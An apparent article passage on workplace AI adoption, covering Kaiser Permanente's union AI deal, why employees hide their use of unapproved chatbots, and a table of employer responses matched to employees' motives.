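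In 2025 the US healthcare company Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 workers, agreed to give workers a say at every stage of decisions about AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes how a small senior group sets the strategy, while thousands of front-line teams identify problems that AI could solve. This could address employees' wish for convenience as well as their fears, because people who help choose a tool are more likely to get one that suits their work. Kaiser is also upgrading an internal project tracker so the whole organisation can see its AI pilots.

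Researchers found that Kaiser's front-line workers were more receptive to AI when the reassurance came from union representatives they knew personally. This fits the idea that a promise works only if people trust whoever makes it, but workers who are receptive to AI may still hide their use of an unapproved chatbot. Nobody appears to have measured whether staff with a job assurance disclose more of their AI use. Comparing Eastern Illinois with similar universities that have no such clause could begin to test this.

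A firm that promises not to cut jobs gives up some possible savings, and if it breaks the promise, employees will probably ignore the next one.

Many executives seem inclined to do the opposite, judging by the layoff plans in Writer's 2026 survey. A threat to dismiss people who don't use AI might get some reluctant employees to try a useful tool, but it also encourages others to pad their logs or pretend to use it. It would also undermine any job assurance from the same employer, because staff would know the firm was willing to dismiss people over AI. An employer can expect people to learn a tool without threatening them, for instance by asking about their work as well as their usage figures, as Shopify does with its heaviest users.

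### Matching the response to the motive

| Why an employee avoids the approved tool or hides her AI use | Response that fits | Response that could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| The approved tool is slow or unsuitable | A better tool that she can get quickly | A ban with no alternative |
| She doesn't know the rules | A notice, or training on specific mistakes | Punishment for a first mistake |
| She expects punishment for past use | An amnesty that also covers performance reviews | A sudden search for offenders |
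| She expects extra work or lost esteem | A promise that she can keep some of the time she saves; managers who are open about their own AI use | A public ranking of who uses AI most |
| She expects AI to take her job | An assurance that she believes and can enforce | A threat to dismiss people who don't use AI |

Most employers should probably start with better tools, because convenience and poor official software explain more unapproved use than fear does. But if an analyst uses a private chatbot because she doesn't want the firm to know how much of her work AI can do, she won't switch to a faster approved one unless she believes the firm's log of her requests won't lead to her losing her job.
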